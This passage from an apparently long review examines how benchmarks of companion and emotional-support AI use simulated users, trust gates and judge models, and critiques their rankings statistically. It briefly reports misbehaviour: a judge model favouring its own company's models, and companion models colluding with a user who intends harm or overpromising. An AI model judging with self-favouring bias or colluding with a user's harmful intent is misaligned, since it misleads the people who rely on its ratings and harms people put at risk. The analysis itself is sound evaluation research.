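| Stays warm but adds nothing new | No change |
| Rushes into advice | No change |
| Is bland: platitudes, practical questions, a change of subject | Falls to 1 if it was higher |
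| Touches one of her sore points | Falls by one |
| Judges or lectures her | Falls by one |

Sore points differ from user to user. This woman's are hearing somebody side with her parents and being told that she is no longer young. Another profile, from Liu, Chai and colleagues' paper on CompanionBench, describes a woman who is getting married next year and is terrified. Her sore point is being told that marriage is fine and she is overthinking it. She closes up at once at the warmest of three sample replies, which calls her "sweetheart", says her fear is normal and predicts that the couple will be happy.

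The table has no class for a good question. No reply can raise the level from 0 to 1, so a conversation only reaches level 1 by falling back from a higher level. This hardly affects what she may say, since levels 0 and 1 allow the same depth, but it means a question doesn't raise the level unless the reply also shows some understanding. Rushed advice doesn't lower the level unless it is a sore point, as it would be for the Maya who wants to be heard.

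The table controlled the conversation only when the researchers generated training examples. One model classified each reply, and a program updated the level and told the simulated user how much it could reveal. In a test, the trained simulator has the whole list in its instructions and has to rely on its training to hold back. A judge model classifies the replies afterwards, and the program works out what the level should have been at each turn.

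### Six replies to one user

Here is an invented conversation with the woman whose parents want her to marry. It splits into two versions at the fourth reply, where one model responds blandly and the other lectures her.

| Reply | What the model does | Level with the bland reply | Level with the lecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Says it must be wearing to be pushed along like this | 0 → 2 | 0 → 2 |
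| 2 | She jokes that company would be nice; the model takes the wish seriously | 2 → 3 | 2 → 3 |
| 3 | She mentions the partner who left; the model stays with the hurt | 3 → 4 | 3 → 4 |
| 4 | Either "Breakups are tough. Any weekend plans?" or "You should be over him by now" | 4 → 1 | 4 → 3 |
| 5 | Accurately names how that reply must have felt | 1 → 2 | 3 → 3 |
| 6 | She says she still misses him; the model stays with it | 2 → 2 | 3 → 4 |

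The model that lectured her is back at level 4, while the one that changed the subject is only at level 2. The second model's sixth reply was just as good, but it can't skip level 3.

Liu, He and colleagues chose this rule because they reasoned that a model could otherwise earn deep trust early and then keep everything unlocked with a long run of perfunctory replies. They acknowledge that no theory they drew on supports it. From level 2, both mistakes lead to level 1, and at level 1 only the lecture is penalized, which they call a defect.

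A lecture does have effects that the level doesn't show. The woman becomes guarded again and colder, which doesn't happen after a bland reply. Even so, it is hard to believe that one distracted remark damages deep trust more than being told to get over somebody.

### Teaching a simulator to hold back

To test whether a simulator follows the gate, the researchers had each simulated user talk to two companions. GPT-4.1 played a good listener, and GPT-4.1 mini deliberately hit the user's sore points. A user who goes beyond surface material with a companion scores 1 for that conversation, and otherwise scores 0. The disclosure contrast is the score with the good listener minus the score with the bad one, averaged over 100 users. It is 0 if every user opens up to both companions, or if none opens up to either.

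Before training, the contrast was 0.090 in Chinese and 0.140 in English. The best trained versions reached 0.530 in Chinese and 0.680 in English, though another Chinese version reached only 0.370. The untrained model revealed core material to the bad listener in about a third of conversations, compared with 3–5% for the trained versions.

The measure compares only extremes, so a simulated user who told everything to anyone who wasn't unpleasant would score close to 1. That user would still reward a model for asking a lot of questions. A third companion that asked many questions and ignored the answers would test the original problem more directly.

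The simulator learned to hold back almost entirely from synthetic conversations. The researchers had about 35,000 real ones between people and an AI companion, but the companion got a "good" rating in only 2.28% of those with a rating, so there were few examples of a companion earning trust. For the synthetic ones, they kept each user fixed and varied the companion's behaviour, sometimes from good to bad or back within a conversation. Three Chinese simulators then differed mainly in their training data:

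| Training data | Disclosure contrast |
|---|---|
| Synthetic conversations only | 0.610 |
| Synthetic and real | 0.520 |
| Real conversations only | 0.080 |

The difference between the first two could be chance, but the simulator trained only on real conversations predicted unseen users' messages better than the one trained only on synthetic data. The simulated users' caution still comes from the researchers' table. When a simulated user opens up to a sympathetic model, this shows that the simulator has learned the rules, but it is little evidence of whether people behave that way.

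A strong model can also follow the gate from instructions alone, without special training. GPT-5.3 had a contrast of 0.600 in English, which fell to 0.360 when the researchers deleted the notes on which level each item required. Deleting the notes made no detectable difference to a trained simulator.

### Whether the gate changes the ranking

A more cautious user matters to CompanionBench only if it changes the tested models' scores. The researchers had 12 models talk to the same 100 users in seven environments, each with a different simulator playing all the users. The same judge scored all 8,400 conversations, which were in English.

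The reference environment was the simulator behind CompanionBench's published ranking. When it was rerun with a new random seed, no model moved more than one place in the ranking. Each of the other five environments had to pass two tests. Its ranking had to correlate with the reference ranking at 0.95 or more, which showed that it preserved the order of the models, and no model's score could change detectably, which showed that the scale was stable.

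| Simulator | Rank correlation with the reference | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Large, trained with gate notes | 0.993 | +0.032 |
| Large, trained without them | 0.888 | +0.062 |
| Small, trained with gate notes | 0.853 | +0.022 |
| Small, trained without them | 0.923 | Not tested directly |
| GPT-5.1, following instructions | 0.972 | +0.521 |

Only the large simulator trained with the notes passed both tests. Its ranking of the 12 models had a correlation of 0.993 with the reference ranking, which means that one pair of neighbours swapped places. Repeating the reference run gave a correlation of 0.986, or two such swaps, so the new simulator reproduced the reference ranking about as well as the repeat run did.

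Using GPT-5.1 as the simulated user raised all 12 scores but moved no model by more than two places in the ranking. Half a point is a large difference on CompanionBench, where 0.50 points separate first place from 14th on the English leaderboard. If somebody tested a new model with GPT-5.1 as the user and compared its score with the published ones, the new model would look far better than it was. Someone who checked only whether the ranking stayed the same would miss this problem. One likely reason for the higher scores is that GPT-5.1's users revealed core material much more often.

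Removing the gate notes from the training data moved models by up to three places in the ranking, at both sizes. Liu, He and colleagues conclude that the gate affects the ranking, because the repeat run moved models by only one place. But the repeat run used the same trained simulator, whereas the versions with and without notes were trained separately. Two simulators trained separately on identical data might also differ by three places.

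The small simulators give another reason for doubt. The simulator trained with the notes ranked one model five places away from its position in the reference ranking, and its ranking was further from the reference than the ranking from the simulator trained without notes. So rankings are sensitive to how researchers train the simulator. Training several simulators with the same recipe would show how much of that sensitivity comes from the gate.

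### Checks against real people

The researchers also showed raters part of a real Chinese conversation with two possible next messages, one from the real user and one from the simulator. Raters took the simulator's message for the real one in 37.8% of 360 judgements, compared with the 50% or so expected if they couldn't tell the two apart. Length may have helped them identify the simulator, since 53.5% of its messages had eight Chinese characters or fewer, compared with 27.1% of real ones. When raters compared whole conversations from the trained simulator and GPT-5.3, they found the trained simulator more like a real person 68.3% of the time.

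People agreed less about depth. Five raters sorted 145 items from the users' lists into surface, middle and core. Their majority choice matched the original label for 77% of surface items, 47% of middle ones and 35% of core ones, while guessing would give 33%. Since people evidently differ about which worries are deepest, it is risky to score models by the depth of what their users revealed. In CompanionBench's Chinese results, the average depth a model reached correlated only 0.25 with its quality rank. Liu, Chai and colleagues see this as a sign that depth measures something the quality score misses, but noise in the depth labels could also weaken the correlation.

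The gate predicted when real people would disclose something, but not how much they would disclose overall. The researchers shuffled the companion's moves within each of 999 real conversations and recalculated the levels. In the original order, users revealed less before the gate allowed it and drew back more often after a bad reply than in the shuffled order. This result barely changed when the researchers replaced the severe rule for bland replies with a fall of one level.

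How often the companion made moves that earn trust did not reliably predict how deep people's disclosures went in total. The first analysis gave a regression coefficient of 0.490, but a single judge had labelled both the companion's moves and the user's disclosures, and might have called a reply understanding because the user then opened up. When separate calls to the judge labelled each side, the coefficient fell to 0.150 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. With depth ratings from a different process, it was 0.018.

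The sample may hide part of a real effect because it includes only people who had something deep to disclose, and nearly all of them went beyond surface material. People may also confide in a machine without trusting it first because it isn't a person, and the gate doesn't account for this. The gate is best understood as a standard for how a companion should earn confidences. The researchers say it doesn't describe how people disclose things to each other.

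The judges also often disagree about how to classify a reply. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the main judge, and GPT-5.5 chose the same class for only 50.9% of 3,000 turns. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.427. A single disagreement can matter a lot, because a user at level 4 stays there if the judge calls a reply warm but drops to level 1 if the judge calls it bland.

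All five human raters belonged to the project team. They rated only the Chinese simulator, while the ranking experiment used only English ones, so no simulator has gone through both checks. The researchers chose the two ranking tests only after withdrawing their earlier conclusion about total depth.

### Other ways to make a user hold back

*PatientAct* (Sabour, Ng and colleagues, 2026) simulates therapy clients and gives each of their memories a trust threshold. Trust runs from 1 to 4 and starts at 2.5. After each reply, a model raises or lowers it by 0.25 or 0.5, taking the client's attachment style into account. Avoidant clients, for example, build trust slowly and react badly to being pushed.

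PatientAct also withholds locked memories from the model that writes the client's messages, so the model can't reveal them by accident. If the therapist gets close to one, the model is told only that the subject is uncomfortable, and the client might go quiet, change the subject or turn hostile. The simulator in CompanionBench always has the whole list, so it could reveal any of it at any time.

Annotators with a background in psychology rated how naturally the clients disclosed things, on a scale from 1 to 5. PatientAct scored 4.15, and the best of three earlier simulators scored 3.65. Without the trust thresholds, PatientAct's score dropped to 3.22. Scores from a GPT-5.4 judge barely changed, from 4.42 with the thresholds to 4.33 without. A judge model can fail to detect a difference that is obvious to people, so researchers shouldn't rely on one alone to decide whether a gate makes users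 more realistic.

The adaptive virtual patient in *Empirically Grounded Behavioral Adaptivity for LLM-Based Virtual Patients in Psychotherapy Training* (2026) uses a running score with weights based on nearly 2,000 hours of real therapy. A judge gives each reply 0 to 2 points for each of three kinds of empathy (i, e and r) and for exploration (x), which means inviting the patient to say more. Apart from a little random noise, each reply adds:

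0.2 × (0.15 + i + e + r + 3x)

The patient starts to share personal details when the total reaches 4.5, and sensitive ones when it reaches 10. A trainee who asks excellent open questions but shows no empathy adds 1.23 points per reply, and so reaches 10 after nine replies. By design, the total never goes down, so the patient doesn't become more guarded after an insult.

In 80 conversations with 20 clinicians and trainees, this patient opened up gradually, while a version that relied on a prompt alone disclosed a lot from the start. Exploration predicted how much more the patient disclosed, and empathy had almost no effect. The formula partly guarantees that result because it gives exploration extra weight, but that weight comes from real therapy. This suggests a weakness in CompanionBench's gate, which gives no credit for a good question by itself. A realistic gate should probably reward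 questions like "What was that like for you?" without rewarding a checklist.

*State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (Mohta, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, still in development, in which a hidden fact becomes available only when the simulated patient's trust is high enough and the clinician has also met a specific condition. Dismissive replies lower trust, while neutral ones leave it unchanged. Under these rules, Maya might mention her nephew's birthday only if she trusts the model and it asks about Sunday, so neither general warmth nor a long list of questions would be enough.

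All these designs assume that the person knows what they are holding back. *Words Caught in the Heart* (Xiao, Chen et al., 2026) points out that people in therapy may feel something long before they can explain it. Its simulator, Pandora, makes the case material available at every depth and varies how clearly and how willingly the client talks about it. Clarity and willingness can change separately, so a client may come to understand a problem and still not want to discuss it. Two counsellors and two researchers judged disclosures by Pandora and five other simulators. Pandora's seemed AI-like in 7.2% of ratings, compared with 43.3–67.2% for the others. A Maya built this way might not yet have worked out how tired she is, and so might say only that she was still in her coat at midnight on Sunday.

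## Turning conversations into scores and rankings

Suppose the Maya who wants to be heard thanks the model and goes to bed. SAGE would record her last emotion score, say 72. EmoHarbor would give her profile and private thoughts to another model, which would rate the conversation on ten scales. CompanionBench would give outside judges the transcript, her profile and a list of what a good companion does. Researchers could also check whether her exhaustion came up and whether the model dealt with it, as Han, Chan and colleagues do with simulated patients in *MedConceal* (2026). The same conversation can score well by one of these methods and badly by another.

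### SAGE's leaderboard

SAGE rewards a model for how the user feels when the conversation stops. Besides the average final score, Zhang and colleagues report successes, where the user reached 100, and failures, where the score fell below 10. These are their results from spring 2025:

| Model | Score | Successes | Failures | Arena rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Latest (March 2025) | 79.9 | 51 | 4 | 2 |
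| GPT-4.1 | 68.2 | 35 | 13 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 65.9 | 35 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.9 | 34 | 25 | 1 |
| o3 | 62.7 | 32 | 14 | 2 |
| GPT-4.5-Preview | 62.7 | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, thinking | 62.3 | 23 | 23 | 7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 61.3 | 23 | 19 | 21 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54.8 | 19 | 24 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 54.4 | 19 | 23 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.7 | 31 | 28 | 10 |
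| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 37.6 | 5 | 39 | 18 |
| o4-mini | 35.9 | 10 | 48 | 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.3 | 7 | 47 | 56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.9 | 8 | 45 | 10 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 31.8 | 7 | 51 | 45 |
| o1 | 29.0 | 5 | 51 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19.1 | 4 | 70 | 56 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are 48 points apart, so a score is of little use without the version of the model.

The Arena column makes the two rankings look more different than they are, because Arena also ranks many models that SAGE didn't test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 30th on Arena but 15th among these 18 models. The rankings still differ, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet is ninth in SAGE. Gemini 2.5 Pro is first on Arena, but a quarter of SAGE's simulated users quit their conversations with it.

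### How much of a ranking could be chance

GPT-4o-Latest had 51 successes in 100 conversations and GPT-4.1 had 35. Another 100 users written by the same method would have produced somewhat different counts. If we treat the two sets of conversations as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.51 × 0.49/100 + 0.35 × 0.65/100) ≈ 0.069

A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far on either side of the observed difference of 16 percentage points, from about 2 to 30 points. GPT-4o-Latest probably does succeed more often, but its advantage could be tiny or almost twice the difference in the table.

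Average scores have the same problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62.9, and o3 and GPT-4.5-Preview both scored 62.7. Gemini had 34 users at 100 and 25 below 10, which by itself implies a standard deviation of roughly 35 points between users. The same reasoning gives about 30 for o3. The difference between their averages therefore has a margin of error of around 9 points, so a gap of 0.2 points is too small to rank them. The models in fourth to eighth place are effectively tied. The 11.7-point gap between first and second place is larger than chance would usually produce.

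These margins ignore that every model talked to the same 100 users. Comparing models user by user can make the estimate more precise, because an especially difficult user counts against both models. If GPT-4o-Latest and GPT-4.1 both succeeded with the same 30 users, then GPT-4o-Latest alone succeeded with 21 others and GPT-4.1 alone with 5, and the interval for the difference would narrow to about 6 to 26 points. If they shared only 10 successes, the interval would run from about 0 to 32 points. The totals are 51 and 35 in both cases, so researchers need to publish results for each user as well as the totals.

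Results also vary between runs with the same users. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, repeated SAGE's test with three random seeds. The standard deviation of a model's average score across runs was between 0.3 and 2.5 points. This variation is much smaller than the uncertainty from having only 100 users, which repeating the test does little to reduce. Three conversations with each of 100 users provide less information about new users than one conversation with each of 300.

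CompanionBench gives some idea of how many users a ranking needs. Liu, Chai and colleagues repeatedly drew smaller samples from their 500 English cases. Rankings from 100 cases had an average correlation of 0.971 with the full ranking, and rankings from 200 cases had 0.987. These correlations are high partly because some of the 28 models are so far behind that almost any sample puts them near the bottom. Models next to each other in the ranking can still swap places.

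### Later scores on SAGE's test

Newer models have passed GPT-4o-Latest's 79.9, but the scores depend heavily on which model does the judging. Huang and colleagues compared several versions of the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Their own training method, CARE, writes a new rubric for every turn, so that a reply might earn most of its reward for comfort early on and for practical help later. The table gives average scores, with the percentage of successes in brackets:

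| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | GPT-5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 9.1 (3%) | 7.6 (2%) | 31.9 (0%) |
| RLVER | 46.5 (22%) | 53.1 (24%) | 65.0 (0%) |
| MICA, another training method | 79.0 (56%) | 83.5 (68%) | 82.5 (6%) |
| CARE | 91.4 (72%) | 98.9 (88%) | 96.5 (30%) |

The ranking is the same with every judge. But RLVER gets its highest average from GPT-5.5, even though that judge recorded no successes for it. GPT-5.5 seems to avoid very high and very low scores, so its 65 isn't comparable to a 65 from another judge or on the 2025 leaderboard.

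A small model that scores 91 hasn't necessarily become an excellent listener in general. The same CARE model scored 55.9 on EQ-Bench3, which tests emotional intelligence through role-play and transcript analysis, while GPT-5.5 scored 83.4 with the same judge.

*ESC-Skills* (Zhu, Dou and colleagues, 2026) tested several recent models with SAGE's 100 users. Qwen3.6-Plus averaged 66.4 with 13 successes. With access to written guides to supportive skills, such as handling resistance, it averaged 72.1 with 31 successes. Successes rose proportionally much more than the average, presumably because many users had already been close to 100. The researchers had refined the guides in conversations with 500 other simulated users, scored in the same way, so some of the gain may be specific to SAGE.

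### EmoHarbor's ten ratings

EmoHarbor's evaluator gives ten ratings from 1 to 5. Four measure whether the replies suited the individual user, the model adapted its strategy, the problem came closer to a solution, and the user's mood improved. The other six are empathy, engagement, human-likeness, consistency, safety and freedom from repetition. The final score is the plain average of all ten, so a model can earn most of its points by being pleasant, coherent and safe.

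Ye and colleagues tested 20 models. Only the top three averaged more than 4. The table splits the averages of eight models into the two groups of ratings:

| Model | All ten ratings | Fit and progress (four) | The other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 4.13 | 3.78 | 4.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.12 | 3.62 | 4.45 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 4.02 | 3.69 | 4.24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 4.09 |
| GPT-5 | 3.77 | 3.60 | 3.89 |
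| GPT-4o | 3.50 | 2.97 | 3.85 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.63 | 2.02 | 3.05 |
| SoulChat2.0 | 1.73 | 1.18 | 2.09 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro is well ahead of GPT-5 overall, but the two are nearly tied on fit and progress. Someone who cares mainly about whether support suits the individual would draw a different conclusion from the four ratings than from the ten. Qwen3-235B ranks first, but it is also the evaluator, so another evaluator should check the result. Ye and colleagues suggest that it did well because of its training in Chinese. That may be true, but bias towards its own responses could easily account for a lead of 0.01.

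The ratings are weaker evidence than they look for the authors' conclusion that language models are good at generic empathy and bad at tailoring it. Models scored higher for safety and consistency than for solving problems, but avoiding harmful remarks for 15 turns is easier than solving somebody's problem in that time. The evaluator also rated both GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 lower for empathy than for the appropriateness of their replies, the opposite of what we would expect if the conclusion were right.

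The test included three small models specially trained for emotional support, which scored 1.73, 2.75 and 3.02. Ye and colleagues present these scores as a failure of specialised models, but two of the three did better than Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model of about the same size, which scored 2.18.

Ye and colleagues also count a conversation as a failure if the user leaves early, because users mostly left when the support wasn't working. In SAGE, users also leave early when they are fully satisfied. We therefore can't judge how well a conversation went from its length unless we know why it ended.

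### CompanionBench's rubric and judges

The judges in CompanionBench rate up to ten capabilities from 1 to 10, and each capability counts only in conversations that call for it. Some resemble EmoHarbor's, such as recognising and validating emotions. Others involve behaviour that a user may not enjoy at the time. To show "calibrated challenge", a model might respond to a user who says they will be alone forever by acknowledging the feeling and then gently questioning the conclusion. "Holding ambiguity" means staying with a problem that has no answer yet, without hurrying to fix it.

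Liu, Chai and colleagues used three judges from different companies: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.1 favoured OpenAI's models by about 0.21 points in English, relative to the other judges' ratings of the same conversations. Ignoring each judge's ratings of its own company's models would address this bias, but it would also give an advantage to models whose excluded judge is stricter than the others.

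To deal with this, Liu, Chai and colleagues used item response theory, a family of statistical methods that testing experts developed to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In CompanionBench, judges take the place of questions. The model is

rating = θ + β + error

where θ is the tested model's ability and β is the judge's leniency. The calculation starts with rough values. It subtracts each judge's leniency from that judge's ratings and averages the results to estimate every model's ability. Then it subtracts the abilities from the ratings to get better estimates of leniency, which it shifts so that they average zero. It repeats both steps until the numbers settle, in fewer than ten rounds.

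Two of the tested models show why this matters:

| Judge | Average rating of Claude Opus 4.8 | Average rating of GPT-5.5 | Leniency (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.538 | 8.567 | +0.477 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8.320 | 8.502 | −0.008 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.152 | 8.027 | −0.469 |

When each model's average excludes the judge from its own company, Claude scores 8.43 and GPT-5.5 scores 8.30. But this removes the strictest judge's ratings from Claude's average and leaves them in GPT-5.5's. Subtracting β from the remaining ratings reverses the order, with Claude at 8.19 and GPT-5.5 at 8.29. The full calculation uses all three judges and gives 8.24 for Claude and 8.27 for GPT-5.5, which count as a tie because their confidence intervals overlap.

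The formula has one leniency value per judge, so it can correct for a judge that scores every model strictly but not for one that scores only related models generously. That bias still affects θ, though the other two judges' scores dilute it.

In the English ranking of 28 models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 (8.21) share first place, followed by a crowded middle group. GPT-4o is second from last at 5.83, although this may be an older version than the one that led SAGE's leaderboard. A Doubao model made for role-play scored lowest, at 4.28. All three role-play models are in the bottom five, so staying in character evidently isn't enough to make a good companion by this rubric.

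The ten ratings are named for different skills, but across the 28 models, each correlates at 0.96 or higher with the average of the other nine. This may be because good companions are good at all ten skills, or because judges form one overall impression and repeat it in every rating. Models differ most in holding ambiguity, where scores range from 3.08 to 8.75. GPT-5.5's two lowest ratings are for helping users regulate their emotions (7.34) and for calibrated challenge (7.93).

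The judges also count 18 kinds of mistake, but the ranking leaves these out. That seems wise for now, because the most serious category includes both colluding with someone who intends harm and overpromising, which makes up 98.8% of the category's events. One published example of overpromising is a model telling a user "I'm happy to just sit here with you", which few people would consider as serious as collusion.

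### Whether the model found out what was wrong

MedConceal scores discovery more directly. Han and colleagues turned online medical questions into 300 simulated patients, who hide concerns such as a fear, a misconception or a worry about money. A program tracks whether each concern is hidden, revealed or addressed. In the first task, the tested model talks to the patient and then lists the concerns it has found. The researchers also gave the tasks to 159 clinicians.

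| Who talks to the patient | Concerns the patient revealed | Concerns listed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 55.8% | 41.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8 turns | 52.2% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.2, 8 turns | 24.7% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, up to 20 turns | 93.4% | 6.4% |

GPT-5.2 listed as many concerns correctly as the clinicians, although its patients had revealed less than half as many. It evidently guessed many of them from the patient's notes. Guessing well is a kind of social understanding, but a model can also guess correctly because most patients with a certain illness worry about the same things. Qwen3.5-9B's patients told it almost everything, but it listed hardly any of it. A test that counted only what patients revealed would have ranked this model far ahead of the clinicians.

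The second task is to address the patient's main concern and guide them towards a plan. Clinicians succeeded in 42.7% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model with eight turns, succeeded in 29.3%. The simulator's rules decide what counts as success, so these figures don't measure how either would do with real patients. Most of the clinicians were also early in their careers.

### What an average hides

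Doctor-R1, a model trained for medical interviews, also succeeded in 42.7% of cases when it had 20 turns, but just over half of its successes were with patients the clinicians failed to help. Both succeeded with 63 patients, Doctor-R1 alone with 65, the clinicians alone with another 65, and neither with 107. A hospital that compared only the average success rates would miss this difference.

In SAGE, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5-Preview had nearly the same average, but Gemini had 11 more successes and 10 more failures. The better choice depends on how bad it is to drive somebody away. Averages can also mask a weakness with one hidden intention, and SAGE's results for single intentions are too uncertain to reveal it. With 12 users per intention and a standard deviation of 30 points, the average for one intention has a margin of error of about 17 points.

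A final score also leaves out how the score changed during the conversation. Suppose Maya starts at 40. One model raises her score to 44, 48, 50, 54, 57 and finally 60, while another lowers it to 30 and then 20 before raising it to 30, 40, 50 and finally 60. SAGE gives both models 60. No single reply can add more than 10 points, so one kind message at the end can't make up for a terrible conversation, but several can. The second model deserves some credit for recovering, since people value that in a friend. But a real user might have closed the app when her score fell to 20. Researchers could publish the lowest score of each conversation alongside the final one.

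Some conversations are pleasant throughout but don't help the user. In one CompanionBench transcript about work, the user says they are going to sleep, and Qwen3-235B wishes them sweet dreams and adds "you've got this". The judge rated the conversation well overall but marked this line as empty encouragement. In one MedConceal case, a patient with an injured knee lived on a remote island and had trouble getting to a doctor. The clinician learned this and suggested a video appointment. Doctor-R1 recommended seeing an orthopaedic specialist from the start and never learned about the island. Across all cases in this task, judges saw at least moderate empathy in 75.9% of Doctor-R1's turns and 23.4% of the clinicians'.

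## Checking whether simulated people behave like real ones

If a real nurse wouldn't mind the five-step plan and would ask a follow-up question, Maya's drop to 43 is a mistake, and every model that sends plans gets a lower score than it should. To find such mistakes, researchers can give people and simulated users the same tasks, then compare how the two groups word their messages, how they behave, how they rate the conversation and how often the tested model succeeds. Two of the comparisons use customer service, where a program can check whether the right order was cancelled. Others cover subjects such as planning, mathematics, writing and depression.

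### Customer service with 451 people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares real and simulated customers on τ-bench, in which the tested model serves the customers of an airline or a shop. The model can look up and change bookings and orders, subject to company policy. A simulated customer normally follows written instructions for each task. The researchers gave the same 165 sets of instructions to 451 people and 31 language models, and used GPT-5.2 as the tested model throughout. Three separate groups of people each covered all the tasks, so the researchers could also measure how much people differ from each other.

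In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the tested model asked for a name, a ZIP code and the order number, one person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, as the same customer, gave the name and ZIP code in full sentences, explained that it didn't remember the order number, and later thanked the tested model for its help. GPT-4o finished in three turns and the person in eight. The same differences show up across all the tasks:

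| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o | Match out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | 7 |
| contain a polite word, such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% | 48 |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 67 |
| switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61 |

The match is twice the smaller figure divided by the sum of the two, times 100. For politeness, that is 2 × 15.3 ÷ 64.3 × 100, or about 48.

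The researchers' User-Sim Index is the plain average of six scores out of 100. Four of the scores average matches like these and cover communication style, how much information the customer gives and when, clarification, and reactions to errors. For the fifth, which compares outcomes, the researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty, find the gap at each level between the tested model's success with people and with the simulator, and subtract the average gap from 100. The sixth compares survey ratings in a similar way.

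| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Errors | Outcomes | Ratings | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B, trained to write as a user | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
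| Claude Opus 4 | 32.6 | 71.9 | 46.6 | 44.9 | 86.1 | 73.4 | 59.2 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators. An earlier version of it plays SAGE's users, and GPT-4o, which plays EmoHarbor's, came eighth, so both models were fairly good choices by this measure. Claude Opus 4 came second from last, which shows that a more capable model isn't necessarily a better simulator.

The index can miss a lack of variety, because most of its behavioural measures compare averages. If half of all real customers said "please" in every message and the other half never did, a simulator whose customers all said it in half their messages would get full marks for politeness. The score for errors is also rough, since it counts words like "instead" whether or not the tested model has just made a mistake.

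The tested model succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" and attribute it to simulated customers who volunteer their details, tolerate mistakes and never really lose patience. That is plausible, but they did not change these habits one at a time to see which matter. The program that checks success is also a poor guide to what customers think, since people considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures.

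The researchers also had GPT-5.1 rate the conversations that people had rated. On a question with three possible answers, it rated the tested model 1.11 points more human-like than people did. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the model again. Its ratings for task completion were slightly lower than people's, although Zhou and colleagues describe simulated feedback as uniformly positive. The higher ratings were for how the conversation felt, which is what a test of social understanding tries to measure.

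More detailed instructions may not make a simulated user more realistic. On 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% seen in people. But the share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and the index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6. SAGE relies on similar instructions about mood and message length, so researchers should check their effect instead of assuming that the simulated user follows them in a lifelike way.

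### Different simulators and different people

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, measured how much the choice of simulator affects a model's score. They tested GPT-4o on τ-bench's 115 shop tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. GPT-4o succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with another GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anyone who switched simulators between testing two versions of a product could mistake a gain of nearly 9 points for progress.

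They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 for most combinations of age and dialect or country, and gave each person four tasks from a set of 18. The set had three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, based on how many times out of five GPT-4o had succeeded with a simulated customer.

GPT-4o succeeded 45.2% of the time with the American participants, close to the simulated average, which was 50% by design. But the simulator underestimated its success on some tasks and overestimated it on others. On tasks where GPT-4o had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks where it had succeeded three times in five, it succeeded with only 39.0% of people. The average gap across the six levels was 15.1 points. "Easy mode" is therefore too simple a description of the simulated customer, since the hardest tasks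 were easier with real people.

Part of this gap would appear even with a perfect simulator. If GPT-4o's true success rate on a task is 20%, it will still fail five times in a row about one time in three, and the researchers would then have put the task in the 0% group. Running the simulated customers again on the same 18 tasks would show how much of the gap comes from chance failures like these.

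Chance in those five runs is unlikely to explain the differences between groups, because every group faced the same tasks and the same simulated results. GPT-4o succeeded with 50.6% of the white American participants who spoke Standard American English, and the average gap from the simulator was 11.7 points. It succeeded with 39.4% of the Black participants who spoke African American Vernacular English, with an average gap of 20.3 points. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% for Standard American English speakers and 33.4% for African American Vernacular English speakers. The difference in success between the dialects remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. A single simulated customer gives one success rate for everybody, so it can't show that the model serves some people worse.

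The evidence on Indian English is weaker. Among people aged 18 to 34, the gap was 18.9 points for both participants in India and speakers of African American English, compared with 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English. But the Indian figure comes from roughly 27 conversations at each level of difficulty, and with a sample that small, a success rate can easily be off by more than 15 points. GPT-4o's overall success did not differ reliably between countries.

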